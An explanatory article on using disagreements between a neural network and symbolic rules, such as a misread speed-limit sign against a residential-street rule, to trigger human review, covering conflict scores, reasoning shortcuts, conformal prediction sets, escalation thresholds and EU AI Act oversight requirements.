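# Detecting conflicts between neural networks and symbolic rules as a trigger for human oversight

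## How networks and rules come to disagree

Some automated systems run a neural network alongside a set of symbolic rules. The network learns patterns from examples and gives a best guess about each new case. A rule is an explicit condition that a program can check. People may write rules by hand, or an algorithm may learn them from data as readable logic. Sometimes the network's answer conflicts with a rule, meaning they cannot both be right, and some designers treat this as a reason to call a person.

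A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules or logical reasoning, though the term has no sharp boundary. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system only if its symbolic part plays a direct role during training or use, for example by constraining or checking something. Their definition includes a program that tests each of a network's answers against a rule, which is all that conflict detection requires, but excludes a language model that only looks up documents.

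### A sign that reads 80

A car turns into a residential street, and its neural network reads a speed-limit sign in the camera image as 80 km/h with confidence 0.96. Confidence is the probability a network assigns to its own answer. The car's software also has a map that lists the street as residential and a rule that limits residential streets to at most 50 km/h.

The ordinary safeguard, a confidence threshold, would let this reading of the road sign through, whether it was set at 0.80 or 0.95. With such a threshold, the system acts alone on answers that score above it and sends the rest to a person. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a program that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-generated and AI-refined. With the threshold at 0.80, the program classified 79% of the reviews by itself, and 94.7% of those classifications were right. That may well be a good trade,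 but about one in nineteen of the reviews that passed was misclassified with confidence above the threshold.

One reply is that the network needs better calibration, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often it is right. For example, about 96% of the answers it gives at 0.96 confidence should be right. *Sem-Detect* calls its own scores well calibrated, citing average confidence of 0.91 for correct predictions and 0.72 for incorrect ones. Those averages show that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a useful but different property.

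Calibration describes average accuracy across all readings with the same confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated network can be much less accurate on the readings that break a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's network reads 1,000 signs at confidence 0.96 and gets 960 right, and that 30 of the readings break the residential rule and 25 of those are wrong. The network is then right about 98% of the time when its reading follows the rule and about 17% of the time when it doesn't, although its confidence is 0.96 in both cases.

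A flag is the signal a system raises when it detects a possible error or conflict. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the method finds. In this example, the flag detects misread signs with a precision of 83% (25 of 30 flags) and a recall of 63% (25 of 40 misread signs). The other five flags are false alarms, cases in which the network was right. The network also has its own precision and recall, for instance at recognising 80 signs, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes the flag or the network.

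A false alarm can still expose a fault in the rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which turns an organisation's policies into formal rules for reviewing contracts, describes three repairs. In the first, the reviewers corrected only the legal meaning of one element. In the second, the program had extracted every element correctly, but the logical formula joining them produced a flag that the reviewers judged wrong, so they simplified the formula and retested it on several kinds of clause. In the third, the rule fired as written on a contract whose context required human judgement. The reviewers recorded an exception for that contract and kept the rule, because a narrower rule might have failed on future contracts.

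All of these have counterparts on the road. The map may list a trunk road as residential. The rule may lack a clause that lets a posted sign override the default limit. Or the street may be a real exception, which a person should approve without changing the rule.

### What can trigger a flag

The simplest trigger is a broken rule. If the rule allows a maximum of 50 and the network reads a sign as 80, the check fails. The checking program doesn't have to read the sign itself. Such checks take little compute, but they miss any misreading that stays within the rule's bounds, such as reading a 30 sign as 50.

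Comparing the network's output with an independently derived answer catches some of the errors that a bounds check misses. A rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, can supply that answer. Given that a street is residential and runs past a school, the engine might derive a speed limit of 30. If the network reads 50, it breaks no upper bound, but the two answers differ and the system can raise a flag. This method needs more facts than a bounds check does. The engine needs data about the school, and an outdated map entry can cause a false alarm that a bounds check would not.

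Sometimes the rules yield no verdict. When the car drives onto a new street that is missing from the map, a rule that needs the street type returns "unknown", while the network still reports 80 with 0.96 confidence. This is not strictly a conflict, because the rules neither contradict nor support the reading. Whether to flag an unknown depends on how much of the world the rules cover. If the map lacks half the streets in a town, flagging every unknown would overwhelm the people who have to respond.

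An unknown result should not be counted as a pass. *Can You Check That?* (2026) describes Touchstone, a tool that uses small language models to automate the running of computer networks. One of its tasks is to spot contradictions between two network policies. Finding a contradiction proves that the policies conflict, but finding none does not prove that they are compatible. When Touchstone finds a contradiction, it sets its confidence in the label "conflict" to 1. Otherwise, it leaves its confidence at the value set by the weighted agreement behind the chosen label. Similarly, a reading of the road sign should not gain support just because no rule contradicts it.

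Disagreement can also arise between two learned parts of a system, with no rule involved. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) scores the conflict between input channels and uses the score to select cases for human inspection. On a standard set of emotion recordings, the 20% of cases with the highest conflict contained 80% of the errors. This was partly because the model was trained to make the conflict score track errors, but without that training the figure was still 71%. These results give some support to the general idea that disagreement marks mistakes, but they don't show what a reviewer would do with the selected cases. They also apply to rules only by analogy, because hand-written rules and input channels go wrong for different reasons.

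### Which designs leave a conflict to detect

These triggers can work only if the disagreement remains present in the system. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, note that a designer may keep the neural and symbolic parts clearly separate or join them tightly so that they train as one. This choice strongly affects whether conflicts can be detected.

Conflicts are easy to detect when the network and the rules are separate. Suppose the network outputs "80" and the rule outputs "at most 50". Both outputs are available at the same time, so a run-time monitor, a program that checks a system's outputs while it is in use, can compare them and detect the conflict.

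Other designs use the rules only to shape training. In the common version the training program adds a penalty whenever the network's answer violates a rule:

total loss = prediction error + λ × rule violation

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a violation. Training minimizes the total loss, so the network may keep violating a rule in some cases if doing so improves accuracy enough elsewhere. Scaraggi and colleagues warn that such soft constraints do not ensure that the outputs satisfy the rules. The penalty also no longer applies once training ends. A network trained with the residential rule can still read 80 on a residential street, and nothing in the running system checks that reading against the rule. The system therefore needs a separate check, just as it would if the network had been trained without rules.

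Hard constraints, at the opposite extreme, make every output satisfy the rules. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.96 to 80, 0.03 to 50 and 0.01 to 30. A final step that deletes every answer above 50 and rescales the rest leaves 0.75 on 50 and 0.25 on 30. The car now reports 50 km/h with a probability of 0.75, although the network gave that answer only 0.03. If the sign actually shows 30, the car's answer is wrong but breaks no rule. Scaraggi and colleagues prefer hard constraints where rule enforcement is paramount. That is sensible for a car's speed, but it removes the evidence of disagreement from the output. A designer can keep that evidence by recording the deleted 0.96 before the rescaling.

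Filters and overrides pose a similar problem at the level of actions. Mättas and colleagues describe shields, run-time filters that block disallowed actions. A shield detects a conflict whenever it blocks an action, but people learn of the conflict only if the designer connected the block to an alert. In a security system that Scaraggi and colleagues discuss, a model assigns a priority to each incoming alert, and the program then looks the alert up in a store of cases that analysts have already judged. If the alert is there, the stored priority replaces the model's. The stored priority is probably right most of the time, but a model that keeps disagreeing with the store may be drifting, and replacing its priorities without keeping a record would hide that.

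In some designs, the network and the rules also never answer the same question. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, uses a language model only for specific elements of a legal test whose wording calls for judgement. A fixed symbolic structure does the rest of the reasoning. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the system produces only one verdict. If the model misjudges an element, the error passes through the rules to that verdict. To detect a conflict, a designer would also have to get an overall verdict from the model alone and compare the two.

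### From conflict to decision

After detecting a conflict, the system scores it, because a reading of 80 with 0.96 confidence that contradicts a firm rule deserves more attention than a reading of 60 with 0.55 confidence that contradicts a doubtful map. Several formulas exist for this score. The system then compares the score with a threshold, the level above which it flags or escalates a case. Escalation means passing the flagged case to an operator, who may be a driver, a clinician or a remote assistant and who must decide in time.

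The road sign case is hard because the operator has little time. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels some 70 metres while an operator takes five seconds to answer. The car therefore needs a fallback, a safe default action that it takes without waiting for a person. In this example the obvious fallback is to stay at or below 50 km/h. This does no harm if the network misread the sign, but if the map was wrong, the car obstructs traffic until somebody tells it so. The system could arguably send the map error to an office for review the next morning instead of calling an operator immediately. The case for an immediate call is stronger where no default is safe, but the operator also has the least time in those situations. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it.

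Scaraggi and colleagues offer the most explicit recent plan for building such a chain around a neuro-symbolic model. Their framework has two switching points. An "ante hoc delegator" assigns each task to a person or the model before work begins. A "post hoc delegator" then either accepts the model's output or calls a human reviewer. Both delegators, the model and the people share a store of rules and facts. The sign conflict belongs at the post hoc stage because it can't arise until the network has produced a reading.

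The triggers they propose for calling a human are more conventional, typically low confidence. They also survey methods that learn when to withhold an answer, either because the input looks unlike the training data or because it lies close to the boundary between two answers. An ordinary 80 sign, read with 0.96 confidence, meets neither condition. They do suggest that a system might call an analyst when its symbolic knowledge equips it poorly for an input, which is close to the "unknown" trigger. They also describe a driving system by Fuchs and colleagues in which a manager program switches control between person and machine only when the situation violates a preset constraint, such as a speed limit. In that system the car's motion breaks the rule, whereas in the sign example the network's reading breaks it before the car has sped up.

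The paper works through two use cases for this design, semi-autonomous driving and the sorting of security alerts, but reports no experiments. It describes neuro-symbolic delegation as largely underexplored. Even a correct flag does not guarantee a better decision, since a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

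### What the EU AI Act requires

Human oversight is also becoming a legal duty. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

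- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The article does not mention rules, conflict scores or response times, but a conflict flag is one way to help an overseer notice an anomaly. By the same reasoning, a filter that silently rewrites every rule-breaking output fits poorly with the duty to enable monitoring, though the article does not forbid it.

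There is no settled way for an inspector to test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists with items such as whether a stop button exists or whether the overseer received adequate training. Checklists are simple to apply, but a car could pass the stop button item even if its driver had only two seconds to press the button. The paper warns that checklists may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk, and that nobody could make one exhaustive.

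The duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. It adds that the dates will hold even if the standards are not ready, and that a system on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

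The car with the road sign is a special case. Vehicle-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under that section, according to the same site's *Article 2*. Article 14 is not among them, but it affects cars indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, regulators who write detailed vehicle-safety rules for AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account.

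## Theory of detection: scoring disagreement and telling when it signals an error

The crudest conflict score is a yes/no violation, which is 1 if the network's top answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. On a residential street with a maximum speed of 50, a top answer of 80 scores 1 whether the network's confidence is 0.96 or 0.40. A top answer of 50 scores 0, even if the network's confidence was 0.51 for 50 and 0.49 for 80.

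### Scores that use the network's probabilities

A finer score adds up the probability the network gives to all the forbidden answers. Suppose the network gives 0.96 to 80, 0.01 to 60, 0.02 to 50 and 0.01 to 30. The rule forbids 80 and 60, so the forbidden probability is 0.97. The remaining 0.03 is the network's probability that the rule holds.

Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that 0.03. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced it as a training penalty, but a run-time monitor can compute it too:

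semantic loss = −ln(probability that the rule holds) = −ln(0.03) ≈ 3.5

Xu and colleagues interpret the loss as how surprising it would be to get an answer that obeys the rule when drawing at random from the network's probabilities. The loss is 0 when the network puts all its probability on allowed limits and about 0.7 when it puts half there. It grows without bound as the allowed share approaches 0.

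For a single rule, semantic loss and forbidden probability rank cases in the same order, so a monitor that checks one rule against one threshold gains nothing from taking the logarithm. The choice matters when a designer adds up scores over several rules, because semantic loss gives one near-certain breach much more weight than two doubtful ones. For example, forbidden probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 have the same sum as 0.99 and 0.01, but the semantic losses add up to 1.4 and 4.6 respectively.

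Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms and proved that no other function satisfies them all, apart from a constant factor. Logically equivalent versions of a rule therefore always get the same score, so an engineer can tidy up a rule's wording without resetting the threshold.

Fuzzy logic doesn't guarantee this. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" with an arithmetic operation, often the minimum or the product. If statement A has degree 0.9, the product gives "A and A" a degree of 0.81, although the repetition adds nothing. The minimum avoids that problem, but when it is paired with the maximum for "or", the statement "A or not A" scores only 0.5 when A scores 0.5, although it is always true.

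The image classifier in *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses the minimum and maximum this way. Each rule takes the score of its lowest-scoring condition, and each class takes the score of its highest-scoring rule. In one worked example, the network gave a blood cell 0.48 for basophil, the correct type, and 0.52 for eosinophil, while the rules gave basophil 0.95. The system then combined the two basophil scores in a weighted sum. As with the overrides described earlier, a monitor would have to compare 0.48 with 0.95 before the scores are combined.

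Sometimes the rule engine supplies probabilities of its own, and the designer can then measure the divergence between two distributions. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where q is the engine's distribution and p the network's:

D(q ‖ p) = sum over all answers of q × ln(q / p)

Suppose the engine assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of 50 and 30, and zero to everything else. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.57. This is slightly more than the semantic loss of 3.51, because the network assigns a higher probability to 50 than to 30 and the engine doesn't. If the engine's probabilities are based on evidence about the two limits, the extra 0.06 is informative. If the designer entered equal probabilities only because the rule allows both limits, the extra 0.06 penalizes a difference that breaks no rule. The order of the two distributions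 also matters. D(p ‖ q) is infinite here, since the network assigns some probability to answers that have zero probability under the engine.

All these scores except the divergence treat the rule as certain, but the map behind it may be unreliable. Dempster-Shafer theory accounts for this doubt by letting each source assign part of its weight to "don't know". Suppose the network assigns 0.96 to 80 and 0.04 to "don't know", while the map and rule together assign 0.90 to "at most 50" and 0.10 to "don't know". The conflict mass is the product of the incompatible weights, 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864. If the map were less reliable and the weight on "at most 50" were only 0.30, the conflict mass would be 0.288.

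The rule used to combine the sources determines what happens to the conflict mass. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.71 on 80 and 0.03 on "don't know". Yager's rule moves it to "don't know", which then holds 0.87. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, compared the two rules on photographs that many people had labelled, using a network that was given no information about how those people disagreed. On the most contested images, the "don't know" weight was nine times larger under Yager's rule, although both rules ranked contested images about equally well. Either rule would work for choosing which cases to review first, but only Yager's output can be read directly as an amount of doubt.

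### Rules that join several outputs

The road sign rule concerns a single output. When a rule joins several, the network's separate probabilities no longer determine the score. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on. Suppose a network gives 0.9 to "red is on" and 0.8 to "green is on". Most neuro-symbolic systems assume that such outputs are independent once the image is given, and multiply them:

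probability that both are on = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Without that assumption, the true value can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. It cannot exceed 0.8, because green is on only 80% of the time. It cannot fall below 0.7, because red is off 10% of the time and green 20%, so both are on at least 70% of the time. A monitor with a threshold of 0.75 would let this case pass, although the true probability of a breach might be higher.

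The gap is wider when the network's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the input shows that exactly one lamp is on but not which, so the network gives each lamp a probability of 0.5. The true probability of a breach is 0, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25, and a monitor with a threshold below that would raise a false alarm.

Independence can also distort what the network learns. Van Krieken and colleagues show that a network with independent outputs can bring the semantic loss to zero only by becoming certain that a particular lamp is off. The network can then no longer express doubt between "only red" and "only green", so a monitor loses a useful signal.

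Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the bias instead to training only on examples that obey the rule. When they also trained on examples that broke it, with both lamps on, they did not observe the bias. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answer that this experiment tested a problem with only one correct way to assign meanings to the outputs. They prove that when several assignments fit the data equally well, independent outputs can almost never express uncertainty about which one is correct. The two results are compatible, but the proof matters more for a detector, because when outputs are assigned the wrong meanings, errors can go undetected by every rule.

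### Which side is wrong

A high score shows that the two sides disagree strongly, but not which of them is wrong. Take a yes/no question on which the network errs 4% of the time and the rule 2%, independently of each other. With only two possible answers, they conflict exactly when one is wrong and the other right:

- network wrong, rule right: 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.0392
- rule wrong, network right: 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.0192

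Conflicts therefore occur in 5.84% of cases, and the network is wrong in 0.0392 / 0.0584, or about 67%, of them. An operator who always accepted the rule's output would be wrong in about one conflict out of three, even though the rule errs half as often as the network.

Independence is again a strong assumption. If engineers trained the network on labels from the same outdated map that the rule uses, the network and the rule will share some errors, and on a yes/no question they agree whenever both are wrong. The figures below keep the error rates at 4% and 2% and vary only the overlap between the errors.

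| Cases per 10,000 in which both are wrong | Conflicts | Network at fault | Network errors that cause a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent) | 584 | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 400 | 75% | 75% |
| 200 (every rule error is shared) | 200 | 100% | 50% |

As the overlap grows, the flag's precision rises because the network is at fault in a larger share of the conflicts. But its recall falls, and in the last row it misses half of the network's errors. A team that reviewed only the escalated cases would conclude that the monitor had improved.

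Error rates vary from place to place. In a newly built district where the rule is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent of the network's, the network is wrong in only 14% of conflicts. The 67% is an average that an operator shouldn't apply to every alert. When a question has more than two possible answers, the network and the rule can disagree and both be wrong.

### Error detection rules

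Developers who have past cases with known answers can measure how often the network is wrong when a particular condition holds. Rules used this way describe when the trained network fails. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, distinguish them from the training penalties discussed earlier, which steer the network during training.

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) develops the theory of error detection rules. Such a rule flags a case if the network predicts a certain class and at least one listed condition holds. In the paper's example, a network that labels photographs of cars predicts both "toyota" and "us" (American make), and the rule treats "us" as evidence that "toyota" is wrong. Conditions can come from domain knowledge, the network's other labels, or a different model. People design the conditions,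 and an algorithm learns from data which ones to use for each class.

The theorems compare the network's precision and recall on one class before and after the system erases the flagged predictions. Let P be the original precision, s the share of the network's positive calls that the rule flags, and e the share of flagged calls that are wrong. The value e is also the precision of the flag. Among all positive calls, a share P is right, and a share s(1 − e) is right but flagged. After erasure, P − s(1 − e) right calls remain out of a total of 1 − s:

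new precision = [P − s(1 − e)] / (1 − s)

Subtracting P from both sides gives the precision-change identity:

new precision − P = [s / (1 − s)] × [e − (1 − P)]

The first factor is positive whenever the rule flags some but not all calls. Precision therefore rises if and only if e is greater than 1 − P, meaning that flagged calls are wrong more often than the network's positive calls in general. Shakarian and colleagues prove this without assuming any of the events are independent.

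This condition is easy to meet. If a network has a precision of 0.90, any flag that is right more than 10% of the time is good enough. A flag with a precision of 12% therefore qualifies, although it raises about seven false alarms for every real error it catches. The theorem shows when removing the flagged calls improves precision, but a flag may need to be much more precise to be worth an operator's attention.

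Erasure can only lower recall, because some of the erased calls were right. The network's right calls make up a share P of its positive calls and account for its whole recall R. Erasing a share s(1 − e) of the calls, all of them right, therefore costs:

recall loss = s(1 − e) × R / P

If a network makes 1,000 positive calls, 900 of them correct, and the rule flags 100 of these calls, 50 of them wrong, then P = 0.90, s = 0.10 and e = 0.50. Erasing the flagged calls leaves 850 correct calls out of 900, so precision rises from 0.90 to 0.944. If recall was initially 0.80, there were 1,125 true cases, and recall falls to 850/1,125, or 0.756. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.847 to 0.840. By that measure, erasure does slightly more harm than good, even though the rule found half of the network's false positives.

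Shakarian and colleagues also ask whether a condition will keep working on new kinds of data, and argue that logical inconsistency clearly will. That claim seems too strong for a single label. If a car cannot be both "toyota" and "us", at least one of the two labels is wrong, but in new data the wrong one may nearly always be "us". Erasing "toyota" could then lower precision. When the data change, someone therefore has to check the learned rules against new cases to see which label tends to be wrong.

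### Correcting and reviewing flagged answers

A system could also replace a flagged answer instead of erasing it. Suppose the 1,000 calls were readings of 80, and the 100 flagged signs were really fifty 80s, thirty 50s and twenty 60s. The best single replacement for a wrong 80 is 50, but relabelling all the flagged signs as 50 would be right only 30% of the time. If the network had already made 500 readings of 50, of which 450 were correct (a precision of 0.90), adding the relabelled signs would lower that precision to 480/600, or 0.80.

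Shakarian and colleagues prove that, in general, relabelling cannot raise a label's precision if the new label is right on the flagged cases no more often than the network's existing calls of that label. The pooled precision is a weighted average of the precision of the two groups, so adding a less precise group lowers it. Recall may still improve, as it does here, where the system finds thirty more 50 signs. The theorem fits their informal observation that detecting errors is often easier than correcting them, since a rule can mark a group of answers as unreliable without providing any information to distinguish between them.

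A person who looks at each sign may have that information. The theorems treat every flagged answer as erased, so they do not cover this case, but the same example can show what review could change. In the table below, the careful reviewer accepts 90% of the correct flagged calls and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented.

| What happens to the 100 flagged calls | Precision | Recall |
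|---|---|---|
| The system keeps them all | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| The system erases them all | 0.944 | 0.756 |
| A perfect reviewer decides | 0.947 | 0.800 |
| The careful reviewer decides | 0.937 | 0.796 |
| A reviewer accepts every call | 0.900 | 0.800 |

The careful reviewer recovers nearly all the lost recall, with slightly lower precision than erasure gives. A reviewer with complete automation bias does 100 reviews without changing the result. The benefit of escalation therefore depends on how well reviewers tell right calls from wrong ones among the flagged cases, and their accuracy on ordinary cases may not predict this well. No reviewer in this scheme can fix the 50 wrong calls that the rule did not flag.

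### Why silence is weak evidence

In the example, 94.4% of the unflagged calls were right, compared with 90% of all calls, so the absence of a flag raised the probability that a call was right by about four percentage points. The gain can be even smaller in systems that reason from intermediate concepts.

In such a system, a network first turns the input into concepts, such as the digits in an image, and a fixed program derives the answer from them. Developers usually have training labels for the answer but not for the concepts, so the network can learn wrong concepts that happen to produce right answers. This failure is called a reasoning shortcut, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) concludes that it is difficult to deal with.

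The simplest example in the 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues uses pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The final answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right, because swapping both digits never changes whether they match. In symbols, a remapping m of the concepts is a shortcut if it changes some of them and yet, for every combination c that occurs in the data,

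program(m(c)) = program(c)

The researchers trained the same model 20 times. All 20 runs learned to give the right final answers, but 11 had also learned the swap. A monitor that checked concepts against answers would have found no conflict in any run. The error would appear only when another rule used the digits, such as one that acts when the first digit is 1.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still predict concepts poorly on more realistic data too. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) tested DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that gives no probability to answers that break its rules. Its concepts and labels were consistent in every case on the four data sets in the main results, but on chest X-rays it got the full combination of symptoms right only 47% of the time and the final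 label 72% of the time. On a digit task designed to induce shortcuts, the figures were 13% and 72%. The first figure in each pair is a strict measure, because one wrong concept makes the whole combination wrong, but none of these errors showed up as a rule violation.

Whether shortcuts are possible depends partly on the rules, and designers can check for them in advance. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) considers every assignment of meanings to the network's outputs that satisfies the rules. If there is only one, no shortcut is possible. If there are more, the analysis measures how many outputs two valid assignments can disagree on. The digit example has two valid assignments, the correct one and the swap, which disagree on both digits. If the program added the digits instead of comparing them, the swap would fail because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1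 have different sums.

### Remedies for shortcuts

The most reliable remedy, according to van Krieken and colleagues, is to label the concepts themselves, which is expensive. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss the limits of this remedy and of training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes to reduce the labelling cost, and reports very good results with few annotations. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change the logical part instead, encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that the way the logic is coupled to the network strongly affects how well the system resists shortcuts. These results do not show that the problem is solved, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic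 AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk.

A more modest aim is to make the system uncertain when the data don't determine what a concept means. For a pair of different digits, it would give a probability of 0.5 each to "0, 1" and "1, 0". A network with independent outputs can't do this. If it gives each digit a 0.5 chance of being 1, it also gives 0.25 each to "0, 0" and "1, 1", so half its probability goes to pairs that contradict the correct final answer. Van Krieken and colleagues solved the digit task with a network that assigns one probability to each pair, trained by penalizing divergence from equal probabilities over the pairs that fit the answer.

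Another method, BEARS, combines several networks so that their disagreement reveals uncertainty. If each run learns the swap with a probability of 55%, five separately trained networks would all agree only about 7% of the time, and in most of those cases they would agree on the wrong digits. A shortcut that training favoured more heavily would go undetected more often.

Disagreement between networks can also show an operator which concept is in dispute. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a bird that the system misidentified. Five networks gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey, although they agreed almost perfectly that its wings were black. Across the data set, average disagreement was about 0.03 for single concepts but about 0.3 for the final label, because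 small disagreements accumulated. A threshold on disagreement about individual concepts could therefore miss cases in which the networks disagree on the final label.

### Sets of consistent answers

COCOCO, a method by Bortolotti and colleagues, reports several candidate answers instead of one. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of cases with known answers to decide how many candidates to keep. For each sample case, the program scores how poorly the right answer fits the network's output, for example by taking the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. It then sets a cutoff so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new case, it keeps every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff. If new cases resemble the sample, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the network's confidence is poorly calibrated.

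COCOCO builds one such set for the concepts and another for the final label, then removes any member that isn't logically consistent with at least one member of the other set. Suppose an image shows two digits to be added, the concept set contains the pairs "7, 5" and "1, 5", and the label set contains 12 and 11. The pairs add up to 12 and 6, so COCOCO removes the pair "1, 5" and the label 11, and keeps "7, 5" and 12. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough and that it removes no more than consistency requires.

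The removal step can discard a right answer, which weakens the guarantee. If each original set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time and the rules are correct and complete, each revised set contains it at least 80% of the time. Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee further. In one image data set, some pairs of classes, such as dog and horse, shared the same concepts, so the rules could recover the right label in only 80% of cases. This lowered the guaranteed coverage of the label to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%.

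On the chest X-rays, COCOCO returned an average of 2.9 candidate symptom combinations, compared with 5.3 for a method that revises only the labels. Its sets contained the right combination less often, 83% of the time compared with 91%. On the shortcut task, the other method returned all 100 possible pairs of digits, which accurately reflected its uncertainty but was useless to a reviewer. COCOCO returned about 12 and still included the right pair 90% of the time. A variant lets the user fix the size of the sets in advance. With limits of two labels and five symptom combinations on the X-rays, the sets contained the right label 91% of the time and the right combination 89% of the time.

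*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, proposes including the rule in the score. If a candidate diagnosis fails a symbolic check, the program lowers its probability before building the set. The paper notes that experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the sets smaller.

Bortolotti and colleagues measured the sets' coverage, consistency and size, but did not test them as a trigger for calling a person. A large set would be a natural trigger, because it means that several consistent explanations remain. An empty set would mean that no combination in the concept set fits any label in the label set. A designer who also wants to flag milder conflicts would have to record what the program removed, since the revised sets are always consistent.

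The method reduces the need for cases with labelled concepts but still requires some to set its cutoffs. Its guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average over all cases, so a car's sets could miss the right limit much more often on streets where the map is out of date.

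## Theory of escalation: setting the threshold for calling a person

A system that calls an operator too readily takes up the operator's time with false alarms, while one that calls too rarely lets errors through. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors and delays cause, how much effort reviews take, and how many cases the operator already has waiting.

### Chow's cost rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, in papers of 1957 and 1970, for classifiers that may decline to answer. Let p be the probability that the network's answer is right, given both its confidence and the fact that the answer conflicts with a rule. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the reviewer is always right. Then:

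expected cost of accepting the answer = 100 × (1 − p)

cost of escalating = 2

The two costs are equal at p = 0.98, so the system should escalate when p is below 0.98.

Real reviews take time and sometimes go wrong. If delay adds 20 and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, escalating costs 2 + 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 27, and the threshold falls to 0.73. For any set of costs:

threshold = 1 − reviewer's error rate − (review cost + delay cost) / error cost

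When an error costs far more than the review and the delay, the last term is close to zero and the threshold approaches 0.95. It can't go higher, because above 0.95 the network is more reliable than this reviewer, and calling the reviewer would make things worse however high the stakes. The formula should use the reviewer's error rate on escalated cases, which tend to be hard. If that rate were 30%, the threshold would drop to 0.48.

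The cost of a mistake also depends on its direction. Reading a 50 sign as 80 endangers people, while reading an 80 sign as 50 only slows the car. If the second mistake costs 5, a perfect review that costs 2 is worthwhile only when p is below 0.60, and a review with a delay cost of 20 is never worthwhile. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a review cost that varies from case to case, so one car could use different thresholds on residential streets and motorways. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes the threshold as an economic quantity, and a system as badly built if nobody can adjust it when the stakes change.

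### Combining confidence with the conflict

The probability p differs from the network's confidence. In the invented road sign example, 40 of the 1,000 readings at confidence 0.96 were wrong, including 25 of the 30 that broke the residential rule. A system that uses only a confidence threshold must accept all 1,000 or escalate them all. The table shows the loss under each policy.

| Policy for the 1,000 readings | Total cost if a review costs 2 | Total cost if a review costs 27 |
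|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Escalate them all | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| Escalate only the 30 conflicts | 1,560 | 2,310 |

Escalating only the conflicts is cheapest in both columns. At the higher review cost, a system that relied on confidence would never call anyone.

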